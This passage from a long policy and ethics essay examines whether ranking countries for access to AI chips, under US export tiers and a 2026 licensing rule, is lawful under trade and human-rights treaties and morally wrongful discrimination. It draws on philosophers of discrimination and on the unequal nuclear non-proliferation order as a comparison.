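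A low ranking disadvantages a country's people and companies as well as the state, which may raise a question of national-origin discrimination. The International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination, which the United States has ratified, forbids distinctions based on "race, colour, descent, or national or ethnic origin". But Article 1(2) excludes distinctions that a state makes between citizens and non-citizens. Article 1(3) protects states' laws on nationality and naturalisation, unless these discriminate against a particular nationality.

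Qatar brought a case under this convention after the United Arab Emirates broke off relations in June 2017, ordered Qataris to leave within 14 days and barred others from entering. Qatar argued that singling out one nationality was discrimination by national origin. In February 2021 the ICJ held by 11 votes to 6 that it was not. The majority reasoned that national origin is a person's bond to a national or ethnic group at birth, while nationality is a legal status that can change during a person's life. Most buyers of H100s are companies, and the court also held that the convention protects individuals and groups of individuals but does not cover commercial companies as such.

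The UN committee that monitors the convention has taken a broader view since 2004, saying that treating people differently based on citizenship can be discrimination if it has no legitimate aim or is disproportionate to its aim. The ICJ considered this view but did not follow it. The ICJ's ruling binds only Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, but another court would need a good reason to depart from it.

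The convention still applies when officials or companies use nationality as a proxy for ancestry. Nvidia's reported checks concern buyers' nationality, not their ancestry. But a supplier that turned away a Malaysian businesswoman because her grandparents came from Fujian would be discriminating by descent, which the convention forbids governments to permit. Such discrimination is a realistic risk in Malaysia and Singapore, where many people have Chinese ancestry and American officials have told suppliers to look out for Chinese front companies.

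The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives somewhat more protection against distinctions by citizenship. Article 26 guarantees equality before the law without discrimination on any ground, including "other status". In 1989 the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, considered a complaint from 743 retired Senegalese soldiers of the French army, whose pensions France had frozen while raising those of French veterans. The Committee held that nationality counted as "other status" and that France had no reasonable and objective ground for the difference.

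The United States has ratified this covenant too, but declared its understanding that a distinction is lawful if it is rationally related to a legitimate government aim. It also considers that the covenant protects only people on its territory. An Indian engineer in California could therefore invoke Article 26 against a rule like the June 2026 directive on AI models, but a researcher in Nairobi who could not get chips would find it much harder to invoke.

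Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights provides a right to technology by recognizing everyone's right to "enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". The United States signed the covenant in 1977 but never ratified it. Germany, Japan and the Netherlands are parties, so the article matters more for their export controls than for American ones.

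Even for states that have ratified the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the Article 15 right to benefit from scientific progress creates no right to a particular chip. Governments must work towards the right over time with the resources they have, partly through international cooperation. In 2020 the committee that monitors the covenant said that developed countries should contribute to science and technology in developing ones. A Kenyan doctor could rely on Article 15 to argue that a foreign government should not needlessly block software that reads X-rays. She would have a weaker claim to the thousands of chips used to train it, especially if she could use the finished product over a network. The right also belongs to people, so a government cannot easily use it to claim a national supercomputer.

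### Political claims to equal access

Many governments have asked for more than these treaties give them. In 1974 the General Assembly declared, in its Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States, that every state has the right to benefit from advances in science and technology. The vote was 120 to 6, with the United States, Britain and West Germany among those against. Such resolutions are recommendations. They can help to show that a rule of customary law exists, but only if states also follow the rule in practice and accept it as law. The countries that owned most of the technology had refused to accept this right.

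China revived the argument in December 2021 with a UN General Assembly resolution on peaceful uses of technology. The Assembly urged states to promote trade in materials, equipment and technology for peaceful purposes, and not to maintain restrictions incompatible with their obligations. The United States and most of its allies voted against it, fearing it would weaken existing non-proliferation controls. The operative wording is cautious enough that a government that believes its export controls are lawful could comply without changing them.

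The Assembly has agreed more easily on AI because it has asked for less. It adopted an American resolution in March 2024 and a Chinese one on building countries' AI capacity that July, both without a vote. The United States supported the Chinese resolution, which included a call for a "non-discriminatory business environment". Six months later, BIS published its three tiers. This was politically embarrassing, but the resolution was a recommendation, and its general wording did not commit the United States to selling chips.

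China has made bolder claims outside the UN. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it said all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, and it opposed using technological monopolies to obstruct others. A month earlier, at a summit in Havana, leaders of the G77, a group of more than 130 developing countries, had rejected technological monopolies in similar terms. In July 2025, the BRICS countries, which include Brazil and Indonesia, met in Rio de Janeiro and called for fairer access to AI for developing countries. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, dozens of governments, including those of the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that drew attention to a voluntary charter on spreading access to AI. The following month, the African members of the WTO asked for more freedom to support their own industries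 and for a fairness agenda "based on symmetry", in the United States' summary of their paper.

The sponsors of these texts also restrict exports. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States alone, which discriminated by country more plainly than most American chip rules do, though it later suspended the ban. India, Russia and Brazil also license sensitive exports. These restrictions make it very hard to argue that states already accept a legal duty to share technology equally. The sponsors' complaints can still be sincere, because a government can accept narrow controls on weapons materials and think a worldwide cap on chips goes too far.

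### Prohibited, arguable and urged

The table groups some practices by legal status. For trade between WTO members, "prohibited" means that a clear rule forbids the practice and no recognised exception applies.

| Practice | Main rule | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Capping chip exports to one WTO member and not another for commercial advantage | GATT Articles I, XI and XIII | Prohibited |
| Refusing a buyer because of Chinese ancestry | Racial discrimination convention | Prohibited |
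| Requiring licences for chips to China | GATT Article XXI | Arguable, with a fair American defence |
| Requiring licences for chips to Malaysia or Brazil | GATT Article XXI | Arguable, depending on evidence of diversion |
| Capping chip exports to Portugal for security | GATT Article XXI | Arguable, with a weak American defence |
| Requiring licences for foreigners in the United States to use a model | Civil and political rights covenant, Article 26 | Arguable |
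| Giving every country equal access to AI chips | UN resolutions and summit declarations | Only urged |

The arguable cases may remain unresolved for years. If Malaysia won before a WTO panel, the United States could appeal to the Appellate Body, which cannot currently hear appeals. Malaysian companies would still have to apply to BIS for licences in the meantime, so their government has good reason to negotiate first.

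## When is ranking peoples morally wrongful discrimination?

A rule can be lawful and still wrong the people it burdens. If a trade panel ever ruled on whether Washington could cap chip exports to Portugal but not to Germany, it would only be interpreting promises between governments. Philosophers who study discrimination ask when treating people worse because of their group wrongs them, whatever their governments have signed. Most of their examples involve employers, shopkeepers and governments dealing with their own citizens, so their theories must be applied to a list of countries with some care.

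### Drawing distinctions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* defines discriminating against someone, in the most general sense, as disadvantaging them because of a trait they have. Requiring a licence for a Malaysian data centre but not for a German one is discrimination in this sense, but that does not make it wrong. Hellman's *When is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) gives the examples of a state that refuses to license drivers under 16 and a company that avoids hiring women between 20 and 40. Both distinguish between people by age, and hardly anyone objects to the first.

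Some philosophers use the word "discrimination" only for treatment based on socially salient traits, meaning those that affect how people treat one another in many parts of life. Nationality easily qualifies, since it affects where people may live, work, travel and borrow. Discrimination puts someone at a disadvantage, but it need not leave them worse off overall. An employee whose boss fires her for being a woman has suffered discrimination even if she finds a better job the next week. Similarly, a Malaysian company that has to wait for a licence is at a disadvantage even if the rule leads American investors to put more money into Malaysia.

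The chip rules discriminate by place and by company headquarters, not by an engineer's citizenship. Under the AI Diffusion Framework, a Norwegian working for a Kenyan company in Nairobi would have faced the same Tier 2 limits as her Kenyan colleagues, while a Kenyan working for a Norwegian company in Oslo would have had Tier 1 access. Philosophers call the effect on Kenyans as a nationality indirect discrimination. The encyclopedia's example is an employer who fires everyone shorter than 5 feet 10 inches, and so fires far more women than men. The distinction between place and citizenship makes little practical difference to Kenyans, because very few of them can move to Oslo for better access to chips.

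Moreau's *Faces of Inequality* (2020) describes a view, once defended by Peter Westen and Joseph Raz, that discrimination is not a separate wrong and apparent cases are wrong only because they deny people something they had a right to anyway. On that view, the Kenyan company has no complaint, since nobody has a right to an H100. Moreau thinks discrimination also wrongs people by failing to treat them as the equals of others. One of her examples is a Colorado baker who refused to sell a wedding cake to a gay couple. The couple had no independent right to a cake, but they could complain that he would have sold one to almost anyone else.

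### Insult, disrespect, harm and subordination

Hellman argues that drawing distinctions between people is wrong when it demeans them, which means treating them as lesser from a position of power. Whether an act demeans people depends on how it is best understood in its social setting, not on what the person doing it intended. For example, a head teacher demeans pupils by seating them on two sides of a hall according to race, but not by dividing them by surname.

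By this test, the public tiers were more objectionable than a quiet refusal of the same licences would have been. A very powerful government had sorted the world into three groups, and BIS later admitted that this reduced dozens of countries to "second-tier status". History affects what such a list means. In 1883 the Scottish jurist James Lorimer divided humanity into civilised, barbarous and savage peoples, each with a different claim to legal recognition, and Kenyans have more reason than the Portuguese to be reminded of his ranking. But the tiers differed a good deal from Lorimer's groups, since Tier 1 included South Korea and Taiwan and left out Switzerland. An official can also doubt a country's customs service without thinking less of its people.

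Critics of Hellman's view ask why social meaning should matter by itself. A tourist who uses a local slur has said something demeaning, but if the tourist could not have known it was a slur and nobody is hurt, the tourist seems to have done nothing wrong. Perhaps the tiers were objectionable only because they did damage or because officials were careless about other people's interests.

Eidelson (2015) argues that some discrimination is wrong in itself because it shows disrespect for the people it disfavours as persons. One form of disrespect is discounting their interests for no good reason. Applying this to Tier 2 requires knowing how officials reached their decision. The exception for small orders suggests that BIS gave some thought to ordinary foreign buyers in 2025, though it dropped the exception the following year.

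Some philosophers think this account is mistaken to treat motives as important. Someone who saves a drowning swimmer in the hope of a reward has poor motives but acts permissibly. By the same reasoning, a list that officials drew up out of favouritism would be acceptable if the risks happened to support the same list. But T. M. Scanlon, the best-known defender of this view, treats discrimination as an exception.

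Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen instead holds that discrimination is wrong because it makes people worse off, and that the harm matters more when they were already badly off. He also counts small harms that add up. A chip quota by itself may do little to a Kenyan company, but the company's staff may also face visa refusals and expensive loans because of where they live. On this view, the tiers wronged Malaysian developers, who stood to lose large projects, much more clearly than Kenyan ones. A cap of 50,000 H100s on a country that might have bought 500 is close to what philosophers call harmless discrimination. Anyone who still objects to that cap needs a different account of why it was wrong.

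Moreau thinks discrimination can wrong people in several ways, any one of which is enough to make it wrongful. It can subordinate a group, leaving its members with less power and making others less likely to take their complaints seriously. It can take away people's "deliberative freedom", the freedom to make their own decisions without having to treat a trait of theirs as a drawback each time. It can also deny people a basic good, something they need to be, and be seen as, full and equal participants in their society. One of her examples is safe drinking water on indigenous reserves in Canada.

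The loss of deliberative freedom fits Tier 2 surprisingly well. Unlike a German founder, the Polish founder of an AI company would have had to consider her company's nationality when choosing its headquarters, investors and data centre site. But Moreau accepts that nobody has a right to this freedom if using it would set back other people's interests too much, so a real risk of diversion could justify limiting it. AI chips are a poor candidate for a basic good, at least while people can use finished models over a network. Subordination is the hardest of the three to judge, because Moreau defines it by a group's standing within one society, and it isn't clear that the world's countries form a single society.

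Hellman (2020), in *Moreau's Pluralism about Discrimination*, finds virtues in this approach but also has worries. One objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes partly to her, is that subordination explains most of the wrong. On this view, having to think about a trait all the time is a serious wrong mainly when the trait marks a group that others look down on. If so, the Polish founder's complaint is weaker than it first appears, and a Kenyan founder's is stronger.

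### Can a people be wronged?

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), John Rawls treats peoples as the members of a just international order. Liberal peoples have equal standing whatever their size or wealth, and so do "decent" peoples, which are not liberal but are peaceful, respect basic human rights and consult their members. Rawls thinks a people is right to care whether others recognise it as an equal. If he is right, an unjustified low rank wrongs the Portuguese as a people, even if no Portuguese company wanted 50,000 chips.

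Rawls also ranks societies, but by their conduct and circumstances. "Outlaw states" wage aggressive war or seriously violate human rights, and other societies may put pressure on them. "Burdened societies" lack the resources or institutions to govern themselves well, and other societies have a duty to help them. His ranking would support strict treatment of North Korea but gives no reason to separate Portugal from Germany. It also makes Haiti's position look very odd, because Haiti is as clear an example of a burdened society as any, yet it faces the same presumption of denial as Russia.

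Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge, among others, object that peoples matter only because persons do. Suppose two equally able engineers, one in Nairobi and one in Oslo, work for employers who each want 3,000 H100s. Neither engineer chose where to be born. Joseph Carens has compared citizenship of a rich country to a feudal title, because both are inherited and greatly improve a person's chances. The Framework would have added another advantage, since the employer in Oslo could have signed a certificate while the one in Nairobi would have had to apply for a licence. Treating countries equally does not fix this. Identical allocations for India and Malta may have shown equal respect for the two peoples, but not for the individuals in them, because India has far more people.

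The view that only individuals count can also support restricting access. If a government would use the chips to watch dissidents, its own people may be better off if it cannot buy them. The people may therefore not share their government's complaint about its rank.

Most buyers are companies, which cannot feel hurt, so the people wronged, if any, are their owners, staff and customers, who may live anywhere. An American pension fund with shares in a Malaysian data-centre company also loses money, but nobody would say that the rule discriminates against Americans.

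### Judging buyers by their country

Statistical discrimination means treating someone by the average record of their group because membership in the group predicts something of interest. Frederick Schauer defends a good deal of it in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). One of his examples is the American rule that made airline pilots retire at 60, although many were still fit to fly. Testing each pilot would also rely on generalisations, because a heart test predicts trouble only from what happened to other people with similar results. Vetting individual companies relies on them too, since an official who distrusts a new firm with no customers and $5 million in the bank is judging it by what similar firms have done.

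Schauer defends only generalisations that have a sound statistical basis, and he accepts that even these may be wrong to use. He was wary of selecting airline passengers for searches by apparent ethnicity, partly because officials tend to give visible traits too much weight, and he thought it might be better for everyone to wait a little longer instead. BIS may have a statistical basis for its treatment of Brazil, but it has not published one. Until it does, Schauer's defence gives that treatment little support.

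People often complain that such rules fail to treat them as individuals. Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, argues that this requires respecting people as agents who shape their own lives, which includes giving weight to what they have done when the evidence is reasonably available. He argues that this still leaves room for generalising. Suppose an Indonesian company has let inspectors into its buildings for three years and accounted for every chip. Officials who ignore that record judge its managers only by their country. A licence requirement at least lets the company present its record, but a national cap can block its application however good that record is.

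In the earlier example, with 50 smugglers among one country's 1,000 buyers, 865 buyers pass the company check and ten of them, or about 1.2%, are smugglers. If 1% of the orders from a second country come from smugglers and nobody checks them, a buyer from the first country who has passed the check is about as safe as any buyer from the second. The first country's record therefore justifies checking its buyers, but it is a poor reason to keep treating them worse once they have passed. If the check catches only 40% of smugglers, however, about 3.4% of the buyers who pass will be smugglers, and some further caution makes sense.

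A country's record may also reflect what others have done to it. Hellman has argued in later work that we have a duty not to compound an earlier injustice by relying on its effects. A customs service may be weak because the country is poor, and some countries are poor partly because of past injustice. American policy may have added to Malaysia's smuggling problem, if smugglers moved there when the 2023 rules closed other routes. Malaysia's record is still relevant to where the next chip will go, but its possible causes are a reason for Washington to share the cost of fixing the problem, for instance by paying for inspectors.

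### Answering for a government or a neighbour

A hospital in Penang that wants 16 chips has not smuggled anything, even if the evidence about Malaysia is good. One could justify burdening it by saying it shares responsibility for what its government or its neighbours have done. In 1948 the philosopher H. D. Lewis called collective responsibility barbarous, because he thought nobody could be morally responsible for another person's conduct. David Miller disagrees in *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007). He describes a worker-run factory that pollutes a river. Workers who voted for a cleaner process but lost still have to share the cost of cleaning up, because they took part in the enterprise and benefited from it. He thinks members of a nation can share responsibility in a similar way.

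On this view, citizens of a democracy could have to bear some of the burden when its customs inspections are lax. Avia Pasternak, in *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States* (2021), ties this kind of liability to genuine participation in the state, which people under repressive governments often lack. This is awkward for the chip rules, because Russians and North Koreans face a stricter rule than Brazilians, whose voters have much more say over their government. None of these arguments makes an honest company responsible for a nearby smuggler it has never dealt with.

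Precaution is a better justification, because it does not depend on blame. A health officer may quarantine a traveller from a city with an epidemic without accusing her of anything. But the officer should have evidence of the epidemic, keep the quarantine no longer than necessary and test her if there is a test. Export controls should meet the same conditions when they limit the access of the hospital in Penang to chips.

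Sanctions are harder to defend, because they often work by hurting people who have done nothing wrong. Cécile Fabre, in *Economic Statecraft* (2018), defends some sanctions as a way to protect human rights, drawing on theories of when it is permissible to harm people. Her defence assumes serious violations by the target, and BIS has accused none of the five countries of anything comparable. The chip licences mostly work by refusing to sell someone the means to do harm, which is easier to justify than hurting a bystander to put pressure on somebody else. But BIS has also threatened import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. If it carried out the threat, a Malaysian furniture maker could lose American customers because someone else smuggled servers, and that would need the kind of justification Fabre requires of sanctions.

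### Favouring friends

A defender of the tiers might admit that risk does not explain them but argue that the United States is entitled to favor its allies. People give friends help that they would refuse strangers, and few would call this discrimination. Allies have also earned this preference by sharing intelligence, hosting American troops and enforcing controls that cost their own companies sales. A government that ignored these contributions would be a poor ally, and its voters might reasonably say that it was neglecting their interests.

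Moreau describes a common view that governments must treat the people they govern as equals, and employers and shopkeepers must do the same for the people they deal with, but private individuals need not when they choose their friends. She finds the usual explanations of this division weak. For instance, she argues that power cannot explain it, because she has more power over her small daughter than any employer has over his staff, yet parents have a great deal of freedom in how they use their power.

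The United States does not govern Kenya, so the common view seems to leave it as free as a private person. But under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, it claims authority over a sale between a company in Munich and a buyer in Malaysia. To that extent it is governing the company and the buyer, and it is hard to also claim a private person's freedom to decide who may take part. Friendship is a reason to give a friend more, but it does not usually entitle anyone to stop a third person from selling to a stranger.

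Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, made a similar distinction on 1 December 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he would accept an American condition that chips made by American companies in Malaysia go only to the United States. He compared it to a Saudi investor who wants oil produced in Malaysia sent to Saudi Arabia for processing. But he would not accept limits on Chinese or other foreign companies that invest in Malaysia and make chips for their own markets. He also said that Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its chip industry, so his agreement is not strong evidence that he thought the American terms fair.

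A seller who is almost the only source of something also has less freedom to choose. Robert Nozick, who defended very strong property rights, thought that the owner of the only waterhole left in a desert could not charge whatever he liked. Rawls assumed that in a fair system of trade the larger, richer economies would not try to monopolise markets or form a cartel. The old English law of inns is a closer comparison than Nozick's waterhole, because people can survive without AI chips and a Kenyan company can rent computing power from abroad. An innkeeper with a free room had to take any traveller who could pay, because the next inn might be a day's journey away. He could refuse a guest who was drunk or violent, but he could not keep the rooms for his friends.

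Immigration is a further test of the comparison with friendship, because governments routinely select visa applicants by nationality. Michael Blake argues that a state may refuse would-be immigrants, partly because it would have to protect the rights of anyone it admitted. But he thinks it may not select them by race, because that would insult its citizens of the rejected race. Sarah Fine replies in *Immigration and Discrimination* (2016) that this leaves out the most obvious victims, the people the state turns away.

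On Blake's argument, a chip rule that treated Chinese ancestry as suspicious would wrong Chinese Americans, but the argument gives a company in São Paulo weaker grounds for complaint. If Fine is right, the company can complain on its own behalf. Blake's reason for letting states refuse immigrants also does not apply to chips, because the United States takes on no duty to protect a Brazilian company by letting Nvidia sell to it. But losing a chip order is usually a much smaller burden than being unable to enter a country. Partiality towards allies therefore seems acceptable where it means quicker service or closer cooperation, but it is a weak justification for closing most of the world market to a country that has done nothing wrong.

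### Conditions for a justified ranking

These philosophers disagree about why discrimination is wrong, but their arguments suggest some conditions that a ranking of countries should meet. None of them proposed this list, which is a synthesis of their arguments.

1. The ground for ranking a country low must bear on the danger that officials cite. Schauer requires this of any generalisation, and Rawls ranks societies by what they do.
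2. Officials need evidence that the ground applies to that country.
3. The burden must be proportionate to the risk, with extra weight for people who are already badly off, as Lippert-Rasmussen argues.
4. No less unequal measure should work about as well. If officials can reasonably check the buyer, Eidelson's view of respect requires them to take the result into account.
5. Officials should state their reasons. Without them, a country cannot correct a mistake, and it is more reasonable to see the ranking as an insult.
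6. There must be a way out that the country can find and follow. A precaution should end when the danger does, and a permanent low rank is much closer to what Moreau calls subordination.

A ranking based on an irrelevant ground is wrongful even if it meets every other condition, but the other conditions can be relaxed. If the danger is grave and urgent, officials may have to act on thin evidence and keep some of it secret. That excuse gets weaker with time, and it does not justify withholding reasons that could be published without harm. Some critics would say that these conditions are too weak, because even a country that Washington ranks fairly still depends on Washington's discretion.

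| Condition | Tiers of 2025 | Arms-embargo list | Five countries named in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant ground | Partly | Yes for Russia, doubtful for Haiti | Yes |
| Evidence | None published for each country | Strong for some | Some for Southeast Asia, none published for Brazil |
| Proportion | Good for small orders, poor for large projects | Poor for harmless civilian buyers | Depends on how BIS handles applications |
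| No less unequal means | Doubtful | Doubtful outside the most dangerous states | Doubtful |
| Stated reasons | Too general to test | Given for the embargo, not for chips | Diversion, without details |
| Way out | None from Tier 2 to Tier 1 | The end of the embargo | No published condition |

The tiers are hardest to justify where they separated countries that were most alike. BIS put Portugal below Germany without naming any difference that bore on diversion. Under these conditions that was wrongful discrimination, though a mild case because it would have had little effect on most Portuguese buyers. The case against Malaysia's placement is less clear, because Malaysia had a real smuggling problem. That could justify checks on buyers, but not a cap that would still have applied to buyers who passed them.

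For the arms-embargo list, the answer depends on the country. The presumption of denial easily meets the first condition for Russia and North Korea, because their own governments would probably misuse the chips. It fails that condition for Haiti, because the embargo there is meant to keep rifles from gangs and has almost no bearing on a university's servers.

The 2026 rule improves on the tiers because it rests on a relevant ground, but its burden could still be heavy. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and analysts there warn that closer scrutiny could slow the industry's growth. If BIS approves legitimate orders quickly and explains what it found, the licences for Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand could meet all six conditions, and perhaps Indonesia's could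 too. Brazil's cannot until BIS produces some evidence. The exemption for American-owned buyers is hard to reconcile with the fourth condition in any of the five countries, because other companies could accept the same reporting duties.

The governments concerned are already looking for ways to get off the list. *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (Ng 2026) reports that Singapore wants "trusted access" for legitimate businesses. That would sort companies by their own records, in line with Eidelson's view. A Thai vice-minister quoted by Ang promised to look more closely at data centres to prevent chips from reaching China through Thailand. Both offers address diversion, but the American condition that Anwar accepted mostly does not. It might keep some chips that American companies make in Malaysia away from China, but it would do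 nothing about a Malaysian buyer who imports servers and sends them on. If concessions of that kind get a country off the list while better customs checks do not, diversion is no longer the real ground for the ranking.

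## What does the unequal nuclear order show about ranking states?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has openly treated its members unequally for more than half a century. It allows five of them to have nuclear weapons and requires the rest, nearly every other country, to do without them. A defender of chip tiers could cite the treaty as proof that states will accept a ranking when the danger is great enough. Whether this precedent supports chip tiers depends on why states accepted the treaty and what they got in return.

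### Two classes and a date

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, whose text is published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in March 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified, China by a little over two years. India first tested a device in 1974, too late to qualify. A country that tested after the cutoff can join the favoured class only if the members amend the treaty, and each of the five can veto an amendment.

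The five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. The others promise not to acquire them, and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their nuclear material. The treaty does not require inspections of the five. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald writes in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that the five voluntarily accept inspections at a tiny fraction of their facilities.

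The other members got two promises in return. Article IV confirms every party's right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", and commits the parties to exchange equipment and knowledge, with particular regard for developing countries. Article VI commits them to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline. The treaty's first term was 25 years. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely, so the non-nuclear states could no longer make renewal depend on progress.

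While governments were still discussing the draft treaty, even France, one of the five nuclear-weapon states, complained that it "sanctions the supremacy of some countries over the rest", as Dombey reports in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. France did not join until 1992.

### Nye's case for unequal possession

Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist who had run non-proliferation policy in the Carter administration, defended the arrangement in a 1985 article, "NPT: The Logic of Inequality". He returned to the question in a 2005 Taipei Times column.

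Nye's column starts from the premise that morality requires impartiality and attention to consequences. He writes that it would be best if nobody had invented the bomb, but that is no longer possible. He imagines governments in 1939 debating whether the United States should build one. They might have said that all countries should have it or none, but if they had known that Hitler's Germany would get it, they might have approved of Roosevelt building it first. Universal disarmament today has a similar problem, because the states most likely to cheat successfully are secretive dictatorships.

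Nye's other main premise is that when a state builds a bomb, people in other countries have to live with the dangers. More nuclear states mean more chances of an accident, a mishandled crisis or a theft by terrorists, and one country's bomb often leads its neighbour to want one. A government therefore cannot treat building a bomb as purely its own affair.

He concludes that countries could impartially accept unequal possession if the states with nuclear weapons:

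- kept them only for self-defence;
- took special steps to make their use less likely;
- used them to help preserve the independence of all states, not to build empires;
- reduced their arsenals as political conditions allowed.

In 2005 Nye thought the treaty came close to reflecting such conditions, although he did not read Article VI as requiring prompt disarmament if that would make the world less stable. In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (2023), he still defended nuclear deterrence on similar terms. Joan Rohlfing of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, replied in *The Myth of Just Nuclear Deterrence* (2023) that nobody can meet his conditions in today's world. If she is right, his argument no longer supports the inequality, because it depended on those conditions being met.

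### Singh's reply

India stayed out of the treaty and carried out five nuclear tests on 11 and 13 May 1998. Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to India's prime minister, defended the tests that autumn in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998).

Singh starts from the premise that all nations' security interests are equally legitimate. He says the five must believe nuclear weapons make them safer, since they insist on keeping them, and he asks why deterrence should work in the West but not in India. He also argues that the 1995 extension made a temporary inequality permanent. India had reason to worry, because China had attacked it in 1962, tested a bomb two years later and then, he says, helped Pakistan's nuclear programme without penalty. India also lacked the protection of a nuclear power, which much of the world had. He concludes that either every country should disarm or every country should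 have equal security.

Singh and Nye agree that the inequality needs a justification, and Singh still wanted the world to abolish nuclear weapons. But Singh takes equality to mean that no state should have a lesser right to defend itself, while Nye takes impartiality to mean counting the danger to everyone, including people outside the state that wants the bomb.

Nye and Singh also disagree about the facts. Nye thinks each new arsenal makes the world more dangerous, while Singh thought India's would help to stabilise Asia. Pakistan tested its own weapons 15 days after India's last test, which looks like the chain reaction Nye feared. Singh answers that Pakistan already had the bomb, citing a 1987 interview with the country's chief nuclear scientist.

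Singh has a good case that the five have not kept their promises. Nye reports that the world's arsenals fell from a peak of about 50,000 warheads to about 13,000, but the countries with these weapons keep modernising them. Tannenwald points out that no institution monitors the nuclear powers' disarmament the way the IAEA monitors other countries, and that the nuclear powers have rejected proposals to create one.

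The complaint about double standards is weaker as a reason for building bombs. In *Just and Unjust Proliferation*, the Princeton political scientist Gary Bass (2020) replies that a wrong does not become right because others do it. Societies also restrict dangerous things to people they can trust. For example, California regulates flamethrowers, and only licensed doctors may prescribe morphine. A country may be safer without a bomb, and the remedy for an unjust world order is fairer policies, not more bombs. But Bass thinks much of the case against new arsenals also obliges existing nuclear powers to work towards disarmament.

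These replies are much weaker for AI chips. Running a data centre is not wrong in itself, and a country is usually better off with one. If a Malaysian minister asks why a German company may buy chips that a Malaysian company may not, the charge of double standards has more force than it does for bombs, because the minister is asking for something useful. Nye's point about risks to other countries still applies, but only to chips that someone is likely to divert or misuse. The comparison with morphine also applies, although a doctor's licence depends on her training, not her nationality.

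### The exception for India

After India's 1974 nuclear test, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose rules came to bar civilian nuclear trade with countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2005 President George W. Bush agreed to such trade with India anyway. In return, India would separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones and open the civilian ones to inspection. The group exempted India from its rules in September 2008, even though India kept its weapons and remained free to make more.

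Critics say that the waiver for India damaged the rules' claim to fairness. Countries that had given up nuclear weapons in exchange for civilian technology now saw India get the technology and keep its weapons. Tannenwald argues that the deal signalled that some proliferation was acceptable, and that it reinforced a view among non-nuclear states that the West cared more about who had the bomb than about the bomb itself. The American motives also weakened the claim to fairness, because Washington wanted customers for its nuclear industry and a closer strategic relationship with India. Pakistan asked for the same waiver and did not get it. It then blocked talks on a treaty to stop producing material for bombs, on the grounds that the waiver was discriminatory.

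Defenders answer that fairness means treating like cases alike, and that India's case was different. India had never signed the treaty, so it had not broken it. The Indian political scientist Pratap Bhanu Mehta, whom Bass quotes, called India a "responsible" nuclear power because it was a democracy and did not spread nuclear technology. Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist had sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Indian leaders thought the waiver corrected an injustice, since the treaty had denied India civilian technology that the five enjoyed. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, supported the deal, which put more of the world's nuclear plants under inspection.

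India's record on exports is a relevant difference. Its democracy is less relevant because, as Bass argues, a nuclear crisis leaves no time for public debate and pushes any government to leave the decision to a few people. But India's export record does not explain why the suppliers exempted it by name. They could have published conditions for any country outside the treaty, such as a clean export record and inspections of civilian plants. Pakistan would probably have failed to meet them in 2008, but it would have known what to change.

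BIS promoted the United Arab Emirates partly for its investments, and other governments likewise can learn little from this about how to earn the same treatment. Unequal treatment can also annoy close allies. In 2013 South Korea objected that Washington let Japan enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel but would not let South Korea do so. Portugal could have raised a similar objection about Germany's place in Tier 1.

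It is harder to show that such resentment changes what governments do. Sceptics argue that countries make nuclear decisions for security reasons and use unfairness as an excuse. In the Hudson Institute's *Haves and Have Nots*, Christopher Ford mocks governments that admit the arrangement is unfair and promise to fix it by abolishing the weapons. The treaty has survived decades of complaint, and Pakistan had a military reason to block the talks, because India could produce more material. Tannenwald replies that countries with no interest in a bomb make the same complaint, and that they have resisted stricter inspections because the burden would fall mostly on them. If she is right, Washington has a practical reason to worry about its chip rules. It needs customs officers in Malaysia and Thailand to open crates, and a resentful government can easily give that work a low priority.

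### The treaty and the chip tiers

The table compares the treaty with the AI Diffusion Framework of 2025.

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Chip tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | States choose to join and may leave with three months' notice | BIS placed every country without its agreement |
| Stated exchange | Peaceful technology and disarmament talks | A larger allocation for undefined "assurances" |
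| Inspection | An international agency checks non-nuclear states; the five volunteer | BIS vets companies; most Tier 1 buyers only sign a certificate |
| Criterion | A nuclear test before 1967 | Two general criteria with no published measure |
| Duties on the privileged | Do not spread weapons; negotiate disarmament | Tier 1 buyers must not pass chips on; none for the US government |

States did not always join the treaty freely, because great powers pressed smaller ones into it and a country outside it has trouble buying reactors. But a state could still refuse, as India did, while Kenya had no say in being put in Tier 2. States also had a good reason to join the treaty. As Nye notes, most believe they would be less safe if more countries had the bomb, so each gains something when its neighbours give it up. It is hard to see what similar benefit Indonesia would have gained from a cap on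 Malaysia's chips.

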